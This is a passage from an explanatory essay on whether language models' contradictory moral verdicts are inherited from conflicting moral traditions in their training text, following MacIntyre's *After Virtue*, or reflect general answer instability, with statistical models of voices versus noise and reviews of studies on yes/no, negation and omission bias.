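# Telling inherited moral conflict from general inconsistency in language models

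## What does it mean to say that a model inherited its moral contradictions?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies train these models further to work as assistants, and people ask them moral questions. The answers do not always agree with each other. In one invented case, a man promised his dying mother never to sell the family house, and his sister now needs an operation that only the sale would pay for. One user asks an assistant whether the man may sell. It says yes, because his sister's need outweighs the promise. Another user gives the same facts and asks whether it would be wrong of him to break his promise by selling. It says yes, because a promise to the dying is binding.

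One explanation of such pairs, which draws on moral philosophy, is that the training text contains conflicting moralities and the model has inherited the conflict. The rival explanation is that language models change their answers for trivial reasons on every kind of question, whether it is about morality, sums or dates.

### When two verdicts contradict each other

Two verdicts contradict each other when they concern the same act in the same circumstances and cannot both be right. If the second user had added that the mother later released her son from his promise, a different answer would have been sensible because the case would have been different. "He may sell" is also compatible with "it would be better to find the money elsewhere", since a permitted act need not be the best one. If an assistant tells one user what a utilitarian would advise and another what a follower of Kant would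 advise, it has described two theories without giving a verdict of its own.

Contradictions are harder to identify when people disagree about whether a detail matters. *Western, Religious or Spiritual* (2023), a study of the now superseded GPT-3.5, found the model more likely to call an immoral action moral when the question presented it as a religious action. People who think a religious purpose can never excuse a wrong will consider this a contradiction, while those who think it sometimes can will see the model as responding, perhaps too generously, to a relevant fact. Deciding that a detail is irrelevant is therefore sometimes a moral judgement, so a clean test has to change only what no moral view takes into account, such as a synonym or the order of the options.

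### How a model comes to have an answer

A model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the longest stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which has only learned to predict text.

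This procedure rewards predictions that match the text, so where writers disagree, the best prediction divides the probability between their views. Suppose that after passages like the one about the house, 60 per cent of writers go on to allow the sale and 40 per cent to forbid it. If the model gives "allow" the probability *p*, its average penalty is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.6. A base model that minimised this penalty would therefore reproduce the split. Real models only approximate this, because the same passage seldom recurs in training and they generalise from passages with a similar subject, genre and vocabulary. A question about keeping promises may resemble one set of documents and a question about a sister's medical need another, and the majority views in the two sets may conflict.

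The software produces an answer by drawing one token after another from these probabilities, which is called sampling. With a 60–40 split, two runs of the same question will disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperatures near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token and repeated runs mostly agree, though rewording the question can still change which token is most likely. Many current assistants also write out their reasoning before they answer, so a chance difference in an early sentence can change the verdict.

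Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using sample conversations, ratings of the model's answers and, often, written principles of conduct. It can settle a divided question in favour of one side, teach the model to present both sides without choosing, or leave the division unchanged. It also adds new moral judgements from the raters and whoever wrote the principles, so an assistant's contradictions may not all come from the pre-training text.

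### MacIntyre's argument

The philosophical part of the first explanation comes from *After Virtue* (1981), by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. It is his most cited work, but according to Angier, in *MacIntyre's After Virtue at 40*, it has remained marginal in English-language moral philosophy, where work on the theories he attacks has continued much as before.

The book opens with an imagined disaster, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* retells. The public blames scientists for a series of environmental catastrophes. Mobs wreck the laboratories and burn the books, and the government stops the teaching of science. Later, people try to revive it from what is left: parts of theories, charred pages, and instruments that nobody quite remembers how to use. They talk as though they were doing science, but their theories conflict and they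 cannot agree on how to decide between them. MacIntyre proposes that modern moral language is in the same state. His fragmentation thesis is that it consists of remnants of older traditions, cut off from the beliefs and practices that once made sense of them.

MacIntyre's evidence begins with moral debates that never end. In the American dispute over abortion, one side reasons from the premise that abortion is murder, the other from a woman's right to decide for herself. Each conclusion follows from its premises, and neither side can show the other that its premises are wrong. Chow, in *Review of After Virtue (3rd edition) by Alasdair MacIntyre*, summarises how MacIntyre finds the same problem in two philosophical theories of justice. John Rawls puts equality with respect to needs first, while Robert Nozick puts entitlement first, so that people justly hold whatever they justly acquired.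 MacIntyre calls such premises incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for weighing need against entitlement. The man with the house faces a small version of this problem, since he has to weigh his sister's need against his promise to his mother.

Both sides nevertheless speak as if they were appealing to an impersonal standard. Because the arguments persuade nobody, each side begins to suspect the other of manipulation, and many people come to accept emotivism, the doctrine that moral judgements only express feelings or preferences. MacIntyre rejects emotivism as an account of what moral words mean, but he thinks it describes rather well how people now use them.

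MacIntyre needs a history to show that something has been lost, because endless disagreement alone would not show it. According to the outline in Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, the rival vocabularies are products of history, and their terms have changed meaning over time. They have lost a shared idea of what human life is for. *Formation, Fragmentation, and the University* sets out the three parts of the older scheme: human nature as it happens to be, human nature as it could be if it reached its proper end, or *telos*, and the moral precepts that lead from the first to the second. Without that end, the precepts remain but have nothing to lead to. Chow explains this with street directions. Whether you ought to turn right at the light depends on whether you are going to the post office, so a person with no destination cannot work out whether to turn by thinking harder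 about the light.

MacIntyre holds that the philosophers of the Enlightenment inherited moral precepts after their culture had given up the end those precepts served. An essay in Church Life Journal traces how Kant, Hume and Kierkegaard kept much of the traditional content, such as the rules about keeping promises, telling the truth and staying faithful in marriage, but looked for a new foundation in reason, desire or the act of choice. On MacIntyre's account they were bound to fail, because the rules had never been based on human nature as it is but were meant to change it. He compares the result with taboo in Polynesia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* recounts that when European visitors asked why certain things were forbidden, the islanders could say only that they were taboo, because the customs had survived after the reasons for them were lost.

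So far this concerns disagreement between people, but a model that contradicts itself is a single speaker. MacIntyre also argues that if nobody can give an opponent a reason to change premises, then nobody has a reason for choosing their own. The choice is arbitrary, and easy to revise when convenient. Someone who chose premises this way might well defend keeping promises one day and meeting needs the next, with equal confidence.

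### From a moral culture to a model

The inheritance hypothesis is that a model's contradictory moral verdicts come from conflicting moral sources in its training text. The argument for it starts from MacIntyre.

1. Modern moral culture contains rival premises that support incompatible verdicts, and it has no shared standard for choosing between them.
2. The text on which developers train language models carries these premises and verdicts with it and leaves the conflict unsettled.
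3. Learning to predict this text leads a model to reproduce the incompatible verdicts, each in contexts like those in which people wrote it.
4. Post-training leaves a good part of the conflict in place.
5. Therefore the contradictory moral verdicts that models give come from the conflict in their training text.

MacIntyre did not make this argument himself; the hypothesis extends his book about human speech to machines that did not exist when he wrote it. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023) makes a similar argument about language models. It describes a model as a small copy of society that retains the history and diversity of its moral ideas. On this view, alignment, the training that fits a model to chosen values, "chisels away" moral systems that were already there rather than supplying morality to a model that had none. This amounts to premises 2 and 3, but it casts some doubt on premise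 4, since enough of this training may leave only one system. However, the paper emphasizes the diversity of moral ideas, and diverse ideas need not be fragmented.

The first premise is a philosophical claim that many reject; some reply that moral debates are by nature endless in any age. The second premise holds only roughly, because training text is a lopsided record of moral culture. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* itself notes that oral traditions hardly appear in digital data, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) says that mainly English training text can tilt a model towards the values of Western, educated and rich societies. Such a tilt might even reduce contradictions if one outlook crowds out the rest.

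Some evidence for premise 3 comes from inside the models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The study trained a linear probe for each category, a simple classifier that finds the direction in a model's internal activity along which a concept varies. The six directions were related but distinct, with an average cosine of 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. This arrangement formed early in pre-training. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that it reflects the statistics of the training text, and that the model represents the tension between moral concerns without having resolved it beforehand.

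This is roughly what that step of the hypothesis requires, but it doesn't show that the model will give contradictory verdicts. A judge can see both sides of a case and still rule the same way every time. The study shows how a model arranges moral concepts, but not how it uses them when someone asks about the house.

The last step is the weakest. Premises 1 to 4, if true, give good reason to expect that models will sometimes contradict themselves on moral questions, but they do not show that the contradictions we observe arose in this way. To show that, we would also have to know that a model trained on text without the conflict would contradict itself less.

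### Weak and strong inheritance

The hypothesis has a weak and a strong version. Weak inheritance is only the claim that the moral sources in the training text conflict. Strong inheritance adds MacIntyre's explanation that they conflict because they are fragments of traditions whose context has been lost.

A library could hold two complete collections, one by Catholic moralists in the line of Thomas Aquinas and the other by utilitarians, with every book giving its reasons and agreeing with the others in its collection. A model trained on this library would learn two answers to many questions, and could contradict itself when a change in a question's wording pointed it to the other collection. This library contains no fragments, but the strong version requires them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers an analogy in which someone tears handfuls of pages from Jane Austen, Shakespeare,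 Mark Twain and others, throws half away, shuffles the rest and tries to read the result as one story. Characters keep reappearing, so the story always seems about to make sense.

MacIntyre's own work gives reasons to keep the two versions apart. *After Virtue* compares five lists of virtues, from Homer, Aristotle, the New Testament, Jane Austen and Benjamin Franklin, and finds them incompatible. Chow concludes that two developed societies, each with its own moral tradition, can reach opposite verdicts, with no neutral way to judge between them. Intact traditions conflict too, but each has a way of working on its disagreements that a collection of fragments lacks. The Church Life Journal essay gives the example of Aquinas, who in the *Summa Theologiae* takes up objections and conflicting authorities one at a time and argues through them to an answer.

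A real training corpus resembles both libraries. It may contain the complete *Summa* alongside many forum posts that use "rights" and "the greater good" without any theory behind them. Whole books might make the strong version false for models, since they supply the context. MacIntyre could reply that the survivors in his story also had pages of science but lacked the practice of science, which no page contains. That reply protects the strong version, but it implies that inspecting a text will not show whether a source is whole, because even a complete book counts as a fragment once its readers no longer live by it. A contradictory verdict is also consistent with either version.

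### The rival explanation

One explanation for a model's moral contradictions is generic non-robustness, the tendency to change its answer, in any domain, when something irrelevant to the question changes. A model computes its answer from all the tokens in its context, including the phrasing, the order of the options and whatever came earlier in the conversation. Next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that two wordings of a question will get the same answer. The model has to learn that they are equivalent, and it learns this imperfectly. Small changes don't matter when the model strongly favours one answer, but when it has only a slight preference, even a comma may change the result.

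The same explanation applies to contradictory answers about a date, a sum or the merits of a film. Under it, moral contradictions would appear even if all the moral texts in the corpus agreed with each other. These contradictions can also recur reliably, because a model can consistently prefer the option printed first or agree with whatever the user seems to suggest.

The two replies about the house fit this account. Need and promise look like two moral vocabularies with different histories, each leading to its own verdict. But both replies began with "yes", and a model with a slight tendency to say yes would have given the same two verdicts and could then have generated a respectable reason for each.

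## Why can a count of contradictions not reveal their cause?

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's moral verdict changes when the same question is put to it in two wordings, measured over many such pairs. It shows how much a model contradicts itself. It cannot identify the cause, because a model with two conflicting moralities and a model with one unsteady morality can have the same flip rate.

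### Two voices

Suppose a model has picked up two ways of answering moral questions from its training text, one that always puts need first and one that always puts promises first. Call them voices. Each is perfectly consistent, so the need voice always allows the man to sell his mother's house and the promise voice always forbids it. The wording of the question selects the voice, and the chance of a verdict is a weighted sum over the two:

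P(allow | wording) = P(need voice | wording) × P(allow | need voice) + P(promise voice | wording) × P(allow | promise voice)

Statisticians call this a mixture. Each voice always gives the same answer, so P(allow | need voice) is 1 and P(allow | promise voice) is 0, and the model allows the sale exactly when the wording selects the need voice. Suppose 80 per cent of wordings do. Two wordings picked at random then produce different answers if one selects the need voice and the other the promise voice, which has a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

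Some researchers think assistants really work roughly like this. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. In its formal statement, a range of possible Assistants remains after post-training, and the context of a conversation affects which one appears. *R²A* (2026) expresses this idea as a formula with the same shape as the one above: the probability of selecting a persona in a given context, times the probability of a behaviour given that persona, summed over all personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises a worry that follows from this view, that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may end up with a patchwork of their values. None of this establishes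 that the personas correspond to moral outlooks such as need and promise, which the inheritance hypothesis requires.

### One stance, disturbed

Now take a model with a single moral outlook, which leans towards allowing the sale. Each wording nudges the leaning up or down by a random amount that has nothing to do with morality. The model allows the sale whenever

stance + disturbance > 0

and forbids it otherwise, so zero is the tipping point. If the disturbances follow a bell curve and the stance lies 0.84 standard deviations above the tipping point, 80 per cent of wordings produce "allow". Two random wordings again disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

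Researchers commonly fit models of this kind to language models' choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) assigns each outcome a utility that varies along a bell curve around a fixed average. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) gives the resulting chance of preferring *x* to *y* as Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / σ√2), where μ is an item's average utility, σ is the spread of the noise, and Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given value. When σ is 1, a gap of 1.19 between the two averages produces the 80 per cent.

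Trying more wordings would measure the 80 per cent more precisely but would not help, because both models already give that number and the flip rate depends on nothing else. Even if the single-stance model were known to be correct, the flip rate would reveal only the ratio between the strength of the stance and the size of the disturbances. A firm stance with large disturbances can produce the same flip rate as a weak stance with small ones. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) draws a related distinction between a model that is robust to framing and one whose stance on the chosen dilemmas is so extreme that its susceptibility never shows.

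The 0.32 is an illustration. Many current assistants do better than that when researchers only paraphrase a dilemma. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five model families kept their verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs, though ten pairs allow only a rough estimate. A flip rate of 10 per cent fits equally well with a voice that answers under about 95 per cent of wordings and with a stance about 1.6 standard deviations from the tipping point.

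Much larger swings are just as ambiguous. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) varied morally irrelevant details of one scenario and ran each version 300 times per model. Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct's violation rate ranged from 0 per cent with certain company names to 88.7 per cent in other variants, while Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B had none in 27,000 trials. A company's name contains no moral argument, which suggests general inconsistency. But a name might also resemble those in a particular kind of document, and so lead the model to answer in a different voice.

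Economists face the same problem when they interpret people's choices. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) lists two common sources of inconsistent choice: preferences that depend on the person's state, and errors in reporting a stable preference. According to *Time Will Tell* (2018), choices alone cannot reveal the structure of preferences without assumptions about the noise. Its solution is to also record how long people take to choose.

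### Two dilemmas in the same two wordings

It is also useful to look at several of a language model's verdicts together, because separate totals can hide large differences in how the verdicts combine. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) imagines two people who each choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C in 100 rounds. The first ranks the three items coherently in every round but uses three different rankings across the rounds. The second makes circular choices in every round, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or the exact reverse. Both choose A over B 66 times, and they choose A over C 33 and 34 times respectively. Because their totals are almost identical, only the combinations of choices within a round distinguish them.

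Separate conversations with a model have no rounds, but we can vary the wording instead. We can add a second invented dilemma, in which a woman promised her late teacher never to publish his letters, but her neighbour needs treatment that only the publisher's fee would pay for. We ask about each case in two forms, "Is it true that …?" and "Would you agree that …?". We assume that the model decides in favour of need in 80 per cent of wordings for each case.

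If the wording alone selects the voice, the same voice determines the verdicts on both dilemmas, so both flip 32 per cent of the time and otherwise neither does. If the wording disturbs each verdict independently, both flip about 10 per cent of the time (0.32 × 0.32). In either case, each dilemma on its own has a flip rate of 32 per cent.

This joint-flip test requires every dilemma to appear in every wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a suitable breakdown, with separate terms for the question, the prompt, and the interaction between the two. A wording that selects a voice changes many verdicts at once, which shows up in the prompt term, while independent disturbances show up in the interaction term. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats the altered prompts as belonging to each question separately, which is enough to measure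 how sensitive a model is but cannot show whether one wording changes several verdicts together.

Random sampling can also produce contradictions. Researchers can estimate what share comes from sampling by running the identical prompt again and measuring how often the answers disagree, a rate called the noise floor.

A low joint-flip rate doesn't rule out two voices. A dilemma about illness may bring out the need voice more easily than one about letters, so the same wording may select different voices in the two dilemmas. If the verdicts in the two dilemmas have a correlation of 0.5 across wordings, both flip about 19 per cent of the time. If the voice is selected at random in each conversation, the rate falls to 10 per cent.

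### When a pull towards "yes" looks like a second voice

A high joint-flip rate can also mislead. Wording such as "Would you agree that …?" may make the model more likely to answer yes. If "yes" means "he may sell" in one dilemma and "she may publish" in the other, a strong enough bias towards yes moves both verdicts towards need, even though the model has only one moral stance.

Reversing one of the questions distinguishes a change of voice from a pull towards "yes". The first question is still whether the man may sell, but the second becomes whether the woman must *not* publish. A change from the need voice to the promise voice turns the first answer from yes to no and the second from no to yes. A pull towards "yes" moves both answers towards yes, which favours need in the first case and the promise in the second.

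The numbers also change. Suppose that the pull towards "yes" or "no" follows a bell curve across wordings and is the only disturbance. The house verdict favours the promise under the 20 per cent of wordings that pull hardest towards "no", and the letters verdict favours it under the 20 per cent that pull hardest towards "yes". Both verdicts flip between two randomly chosen wordings only when one comes from each group, which has a probability of 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08.

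| What the wording does | Neither verdict flips | One flips | Both flip | Both flip towards the same side (need or promise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects one of two voices | 68% | 0% | 32% | 32% |
| Disturbs each verdict independently | 46% | 44% | 10% | 5% |
| Pulls towards "yes" or "no"; "yes" favours need in both questions | 68% | 0% | 32% | 32% |
| Pulls towards "yes" or "no"; "yes" favours need in one question and the promise in the other | 44% | 48% | 8% | 0% |

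The first and third rows are identical, so researchers who never reverse their questions could mistake a model's habit of saying yes for moral conflict.

Reversing the questions does not remove every shared disturbance. A wording that makes suffering more vivid could push a model with a single stance towards need in both dilemmas, whichever way the questions run. Testing more dilemmas would help distinguish such a push from two conflicting voices. A shared push should flip the model's answer most often in dilemmas where it only weakly favours its usual answer. Two perfectly consistent voices would produce the same flip rate in every dilemma they disagree about and no flips in the rest. Real voices would be less consistent, so the difference could be hard to see.

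### A test on seven models

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of one noisy outlook with several. The researchers had seven models with publicly available weights compare every pair among 50 people in Moral Machine dilemmas, where a runaway car must hit one person or another. The models also compared 50 jokes for funniness, 50 American cities for population and 50 isotopes for half-life. The researchers varied the prompt wording, the order of the options and their labels.

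Suppose a model has a single ranking with independent noise on each item. If it chooses the first item over the second at least half the time, and the second over the third at least half the time, it must choose the first over the third at least as often as the larger of those two rates. GPT-OSS 20B broke this rule. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations beyond what the noise would explain appeared in nearly every combination of model and task, and they remained when the researchers held the prompt and the order fixed.

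Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. On pairs held back from the fitting, the mixture usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The gain on half-lives makes it hard to read a mixture as inherited moral conflict, because half-lives are matters of fact. Qwen 2.5 14B needed the equivalent of about 4.5 rankings on half-lives, against 2.8 on moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B needed only one on moral dilemmas and about three on jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver forty-first by population in its main ranking but third in two others, a position that no community of writers holds.

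Chawla and colleagues interpret the moral mixtures as plural values and the factual ones as structured confusion. That may be right, but the distinction comes from knowing what the questions are about, not from the statistics. Some of the moral rankings are also hard to recognise as moralities. In the human data, one large group protected children and pregnant women, and a smaller one protected lawful, high-status people. Gemma 3 12B's two main rankings matched neither group's.

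The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a mixture of rankings from noise that affects several comparisons together, such as the push towards need described above. In simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and its estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas is 4.9. The study therefore gives good reason to reject a single ranking with independent noise, but much weaker reason to believe in a mixture of several moral rankings.

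### What other evidence can add

Researchers need to control for the form of the question before interpreting a pattern of flips. A yes/no question ties the verdict to an answer word and its printed position, so Huang calls the cause of a flip "underidentified". Some models lean towards the word "no" and others towards the affirmative verdict. Human answers may be a poor guide to these biases, since PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a strong yes–no bias in models that human participants did not share.

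A model's contradictions on factual questions provide a baseline for its contradictions on moral ones. If it reverses its answers about half-lives as often, and in as patterned a way, as its answers about promises, its moral reversals need no moral explanation. The pattern of moral reversals can then show whether verdicts shift together towards the same consideration, and whether these groups of verdicts resemble any known moral outlook.

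Even if a model's answers clearly expressed two distinct moral views, they would not show where those views came from, because post-training can also supply moral views. To trace a view to the pretraining text, researchers have to change that text and keep the rest of the training the same.

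## How much of a moral contradiction comes from the way the question is put?

Suppose one user asks a model whether it approves of the man selling his mother's house, another asks whether it opposes the sale, and the model answers "no" both times. The model may simply be biased towards the word "no", or towards whichever option comes last in the prompt.

Huang tested this possibility between June and August 2026, using twenty moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Most models ran at several settings for how much they reason before answering, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. The dilemmas cover topics such as sacrificing a person for the greater good, redistribution and assisted dying. In each, one option does more good but causes harm or breaks a moral rule, as selling the house would, and the other follows the rule. The main results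 use only eighteen of the dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about a vet.

### Taking a yes/no answer apart

Huang varied three features of the question independently, starting with its polarity: "Do you approve …?" or "Do you oppose …?" A model with a settled stance says yes to one and no to the other. The usual test compares the answers to these two questions, and its result amounts to

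apparent bias = P(yes | approve) + P(yes | oppose) − 1

This is 0 for a consistent model, +1 for a model that always says yes, and −1 for a model that always says no.

Huang also varied the printed order, so that the prompt offered "yes or no" in one version and "no or yes" in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning switched off, had an apparent bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, meaning it answered "no" about 95 per cent of the time, averaged over the two questions. Huang's figures imply a bias of −0.49 when "no" came first, or "no" about 75 per cent of the time. The average of the two values, −0.70, is the bias towards the word "no", which remains when the order changes. Half the difference between them, −0.21, is the bias due to position, which here favours the option printed last.

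A preference for "yes" could still be a preference for the word itself or for the affirmative verdict. To separate these, Huang replaced the words with letters, so that "A" meant yes and "B" meant no in one version and the reverse in another. A model biased toward the letter A keeps choosing it when its meaning changes, while a model biased toward the affirmative verdict chooses whichever letter means yes, whether the question is about approving or opposing. Huang calls this second bias verdict attachment.

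| Model, without extended reasoning | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

When letters replaced the words "yes" and "no", Luna chose the letter for "yes" about 71 per cent of the time across the two opposed questions. Huang found the same tendency with other pairs of labels, such as numerals and plus and minus signs, and at every reasoning setting. The usual test would still make Luna look like one of the best of the ten models, and Sonnet 4.5 the worst.

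Both headline figures need some caution. The yes/no figures for Sonnet 4.5 rest on 43 per cent of the planned comparisons, because the software could not read many of its answers as a plain yes or no. Luna's verdict attachment depends on how Huang reversed the question. In the main experiment, Huang changed only one word, from "approve" to "oppose". When Huang instead rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, the attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a margin of error that included zero, and a pull towards the word "no" appeared. Reversing a question in only one way is therefore not enough to establish how biased a model is.

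Huang found at least one bias of this kind that was distinguishable from zero in all 23 configurations, and in 20 of them after correcting for the number of comparisons and excluding very small effects. The direction of the bias varied between models, so no single correction would suit all of them. In the yes/no questions, the two Gemini models favoured the option printed first, while the Claude models with a sizeable position bias favoured the one printed last.

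Reasoning before answering reduced some pulls but not others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the pull of position but not that of the word. Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three reasoning settings, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. The usual test would have missed this improvement.

### Why settled dilemmas hide the problem

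A model can be very sensitive to the form of a question and still answer some dilemmas consistently. Huang describes this with the formula

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where *p* is the probability that the model chooses the course that does more good. The stance θ runs from −1, entirely for keeping the rule, to +1, entirely for the greater good. The form of the question pushes the model by an amount *m*, in the same units. For a pull towards a word, the plus sign applies when "yes" stands for the greater good and the minus sign when "no" does, so *m* is negative for a model drawn to "no". The number *s* determines how abruptly the choice changes as the stance crosses the midpoint, with a small *s* meaning a sudden switch. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the result into a probability.

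A model with *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2 chooses the greater good 73 per cent of the time under one form of the question and 27 per cent under the other on a dilemma where it has no preference (θ = 0). On a dilemma where it strongly favours the greater good (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99 and 95 per cent. The push is equally large in both cases, but a researcher who tested only the second dilemma would find that the model hardly ever contradicts itself.

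A low bias score can therefore have several causes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning seems to resist the pull of words, since its estimated *m* was −0.03 even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close to its midpoint, where a pull would show. But it still had a verdict attachment of +0.22 when letters replaced the words. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near its midpoint, and Huang's fit suggests that its score is low because large pulls in opposite directions offset each other. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so abruptly (*s* = 0.03) that the data provide little evidence of how sensitive it is.

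Huang tested the formula by predicting Haiku 4.5's average biases on ten new dilemmas before analysing its yes/no answers. For the word, the predicted bias was −0.44 and the measured bias was −0.49; for position, the predicted bias was −0.37 and the measured bias was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The formula predicts a model's average behaviour better than it predicts whether the model will contradict itself about a particular case.

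### Ratings and free text

Huang measured the stance θ by having the models rate the acceptability of each course on a numerical scale, without asking any yes/no questions. The 24 versions varied the range and direction of the scale, the moral word and the course under discussion. The stance is the average rating of the course that does more good minus the average rating of the course that keeps the rule.

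These ratings were much steadier than the yes/no answers. A model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by about 0.14 between versions, on a scale two units wide, while the apparent bias in the yes/no questions reached 0.91. In the typical configuration, sampling randomness accounted for only 9.8 per cent of the variance between versions, and 40 per cent of repeated rating questions received the same answer every time. Most of the inconsistency in the ratings came from the wording and the scale, so running the same prompt more often would not have removed it.

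In another experiment, the models stated their decisions in their own words, and two other models classified the responses. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5 per cent of the 23,035 responses, and in those cases they always agreed on which side the model had taken. The decisions also followed the ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. The classifiers' agreement shows that the decisions were clearly written, but not that a model would make the same decision if the question were worded differently. The correlation is better evidence of a stable stance, because the ratings and the written decisions use different answer formats.

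Real moral differences between models persist across these formats. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99, compared with an average of −0.67 across models, and it also chose the sacrificial action when it answered in free text. So models can hold stable moral positions that yes/no questions obscure.

All of Huang's questions were moral, so the study has no non-moral baseline. These data don't show whether Sonnet 4.5 would also answer "no" to both "Is Denver larger than Boston?" and "Is Denver smaller than Boston?"

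### "Should" and "should not"

According to Huang, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models gave the same answer to a moral question and its reversal far more often than people do, and that the effect was stable when the models answered again. Huang followed their method in the experiment that rewrote the whole question, and found an even stronger apparent bias in the two Claude models tested this way, −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5 and −0.94 for Haiku 4.5.

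Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, looked for a similar failure using negation. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas from fields such as medicine, finance and war. Each dilemma ended with a proposal, and the model had to agree or disagree. The simplest pair of proposals was "They should do it" and "They should not do it". Two further versions also mentioned the goal, for example that a man should save his daughter even if it means he must rob a store. Each model answered each version 30 times.

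The study counts agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the act. By this measure, four small open-weight models endorsed the act 24 per cent of the time under "should" and 77 per cent under "should not". The jump follows from a habit of disagreeing, though it looks like a change of moral view. The models agreed with "should" 24 per cent of the time and with "should not" 23 per cent of the time, so they rejected each proposal in about three quarters of cases. Elkins and Chun calculate an apparent bias, as defined above, of −0.54 for these four models, −0.08 for the American commercial models and +0.16 for the Chinese ones.

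Rejecting both proposals can be coherent. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can deny both that a person should do it and that the person should not do it. Elkins and Chun considered this possibility, but human coders who read 198 of the responses found that view in only one.

The coders also found that the agree/disagree answers often did not match what the models had written. Of 102 responses that the study's automatic count treated as endorsing the act, 39 did not endorse it, and in 25 of those the reasoning was against it. The coders put genuine support across all the models at 26 per cent under the simple negation, compared with 34 per cent under "should". Much of the apparent change of view therefore disappears when people read the whole response.

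The format of the task probably contributes to the contradictions. The prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with a proposal without defining what it was agreeing with, and the model had to give its decision before its reasons. In the case of the man who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery, the American models' measured endorsement of robbery rose from 40 to 98 per cent when the proposal was changed to say he should *not* rob it. These models may have used "disagree" to mean they disapproved of robbery. The study offers no way to check this for the responses that nobody coded by hand.

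The effect did not shrink when Elkins and Chun set the temperature to zero, so chance does not explain the results. They tested only moral dilemmas, so they cannot say whether moral questions make negation harder for models. But they cite earlier benchmarks in which models mishandled negation in ordinary comprehension tasks, and those failures favour a general lack of robustness as the explanation.

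### A preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by not acting. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested for it by changing what happens if nobody intervenes. In one of their cases, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" to both means the deer lives in one version and dies in the other.

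The researchers built 218 such pairs from difficult cases in an existing collection. To choose the cases, they had a language model play five philosophers, including a utilitarian, a Kantian and an Aristotelian. They kept the cases where at least one philosopher consistently favoured the act and another consistently opposed it. Eight models then answered without playing any role.

| Model | "No" to both versions | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred in both |
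|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

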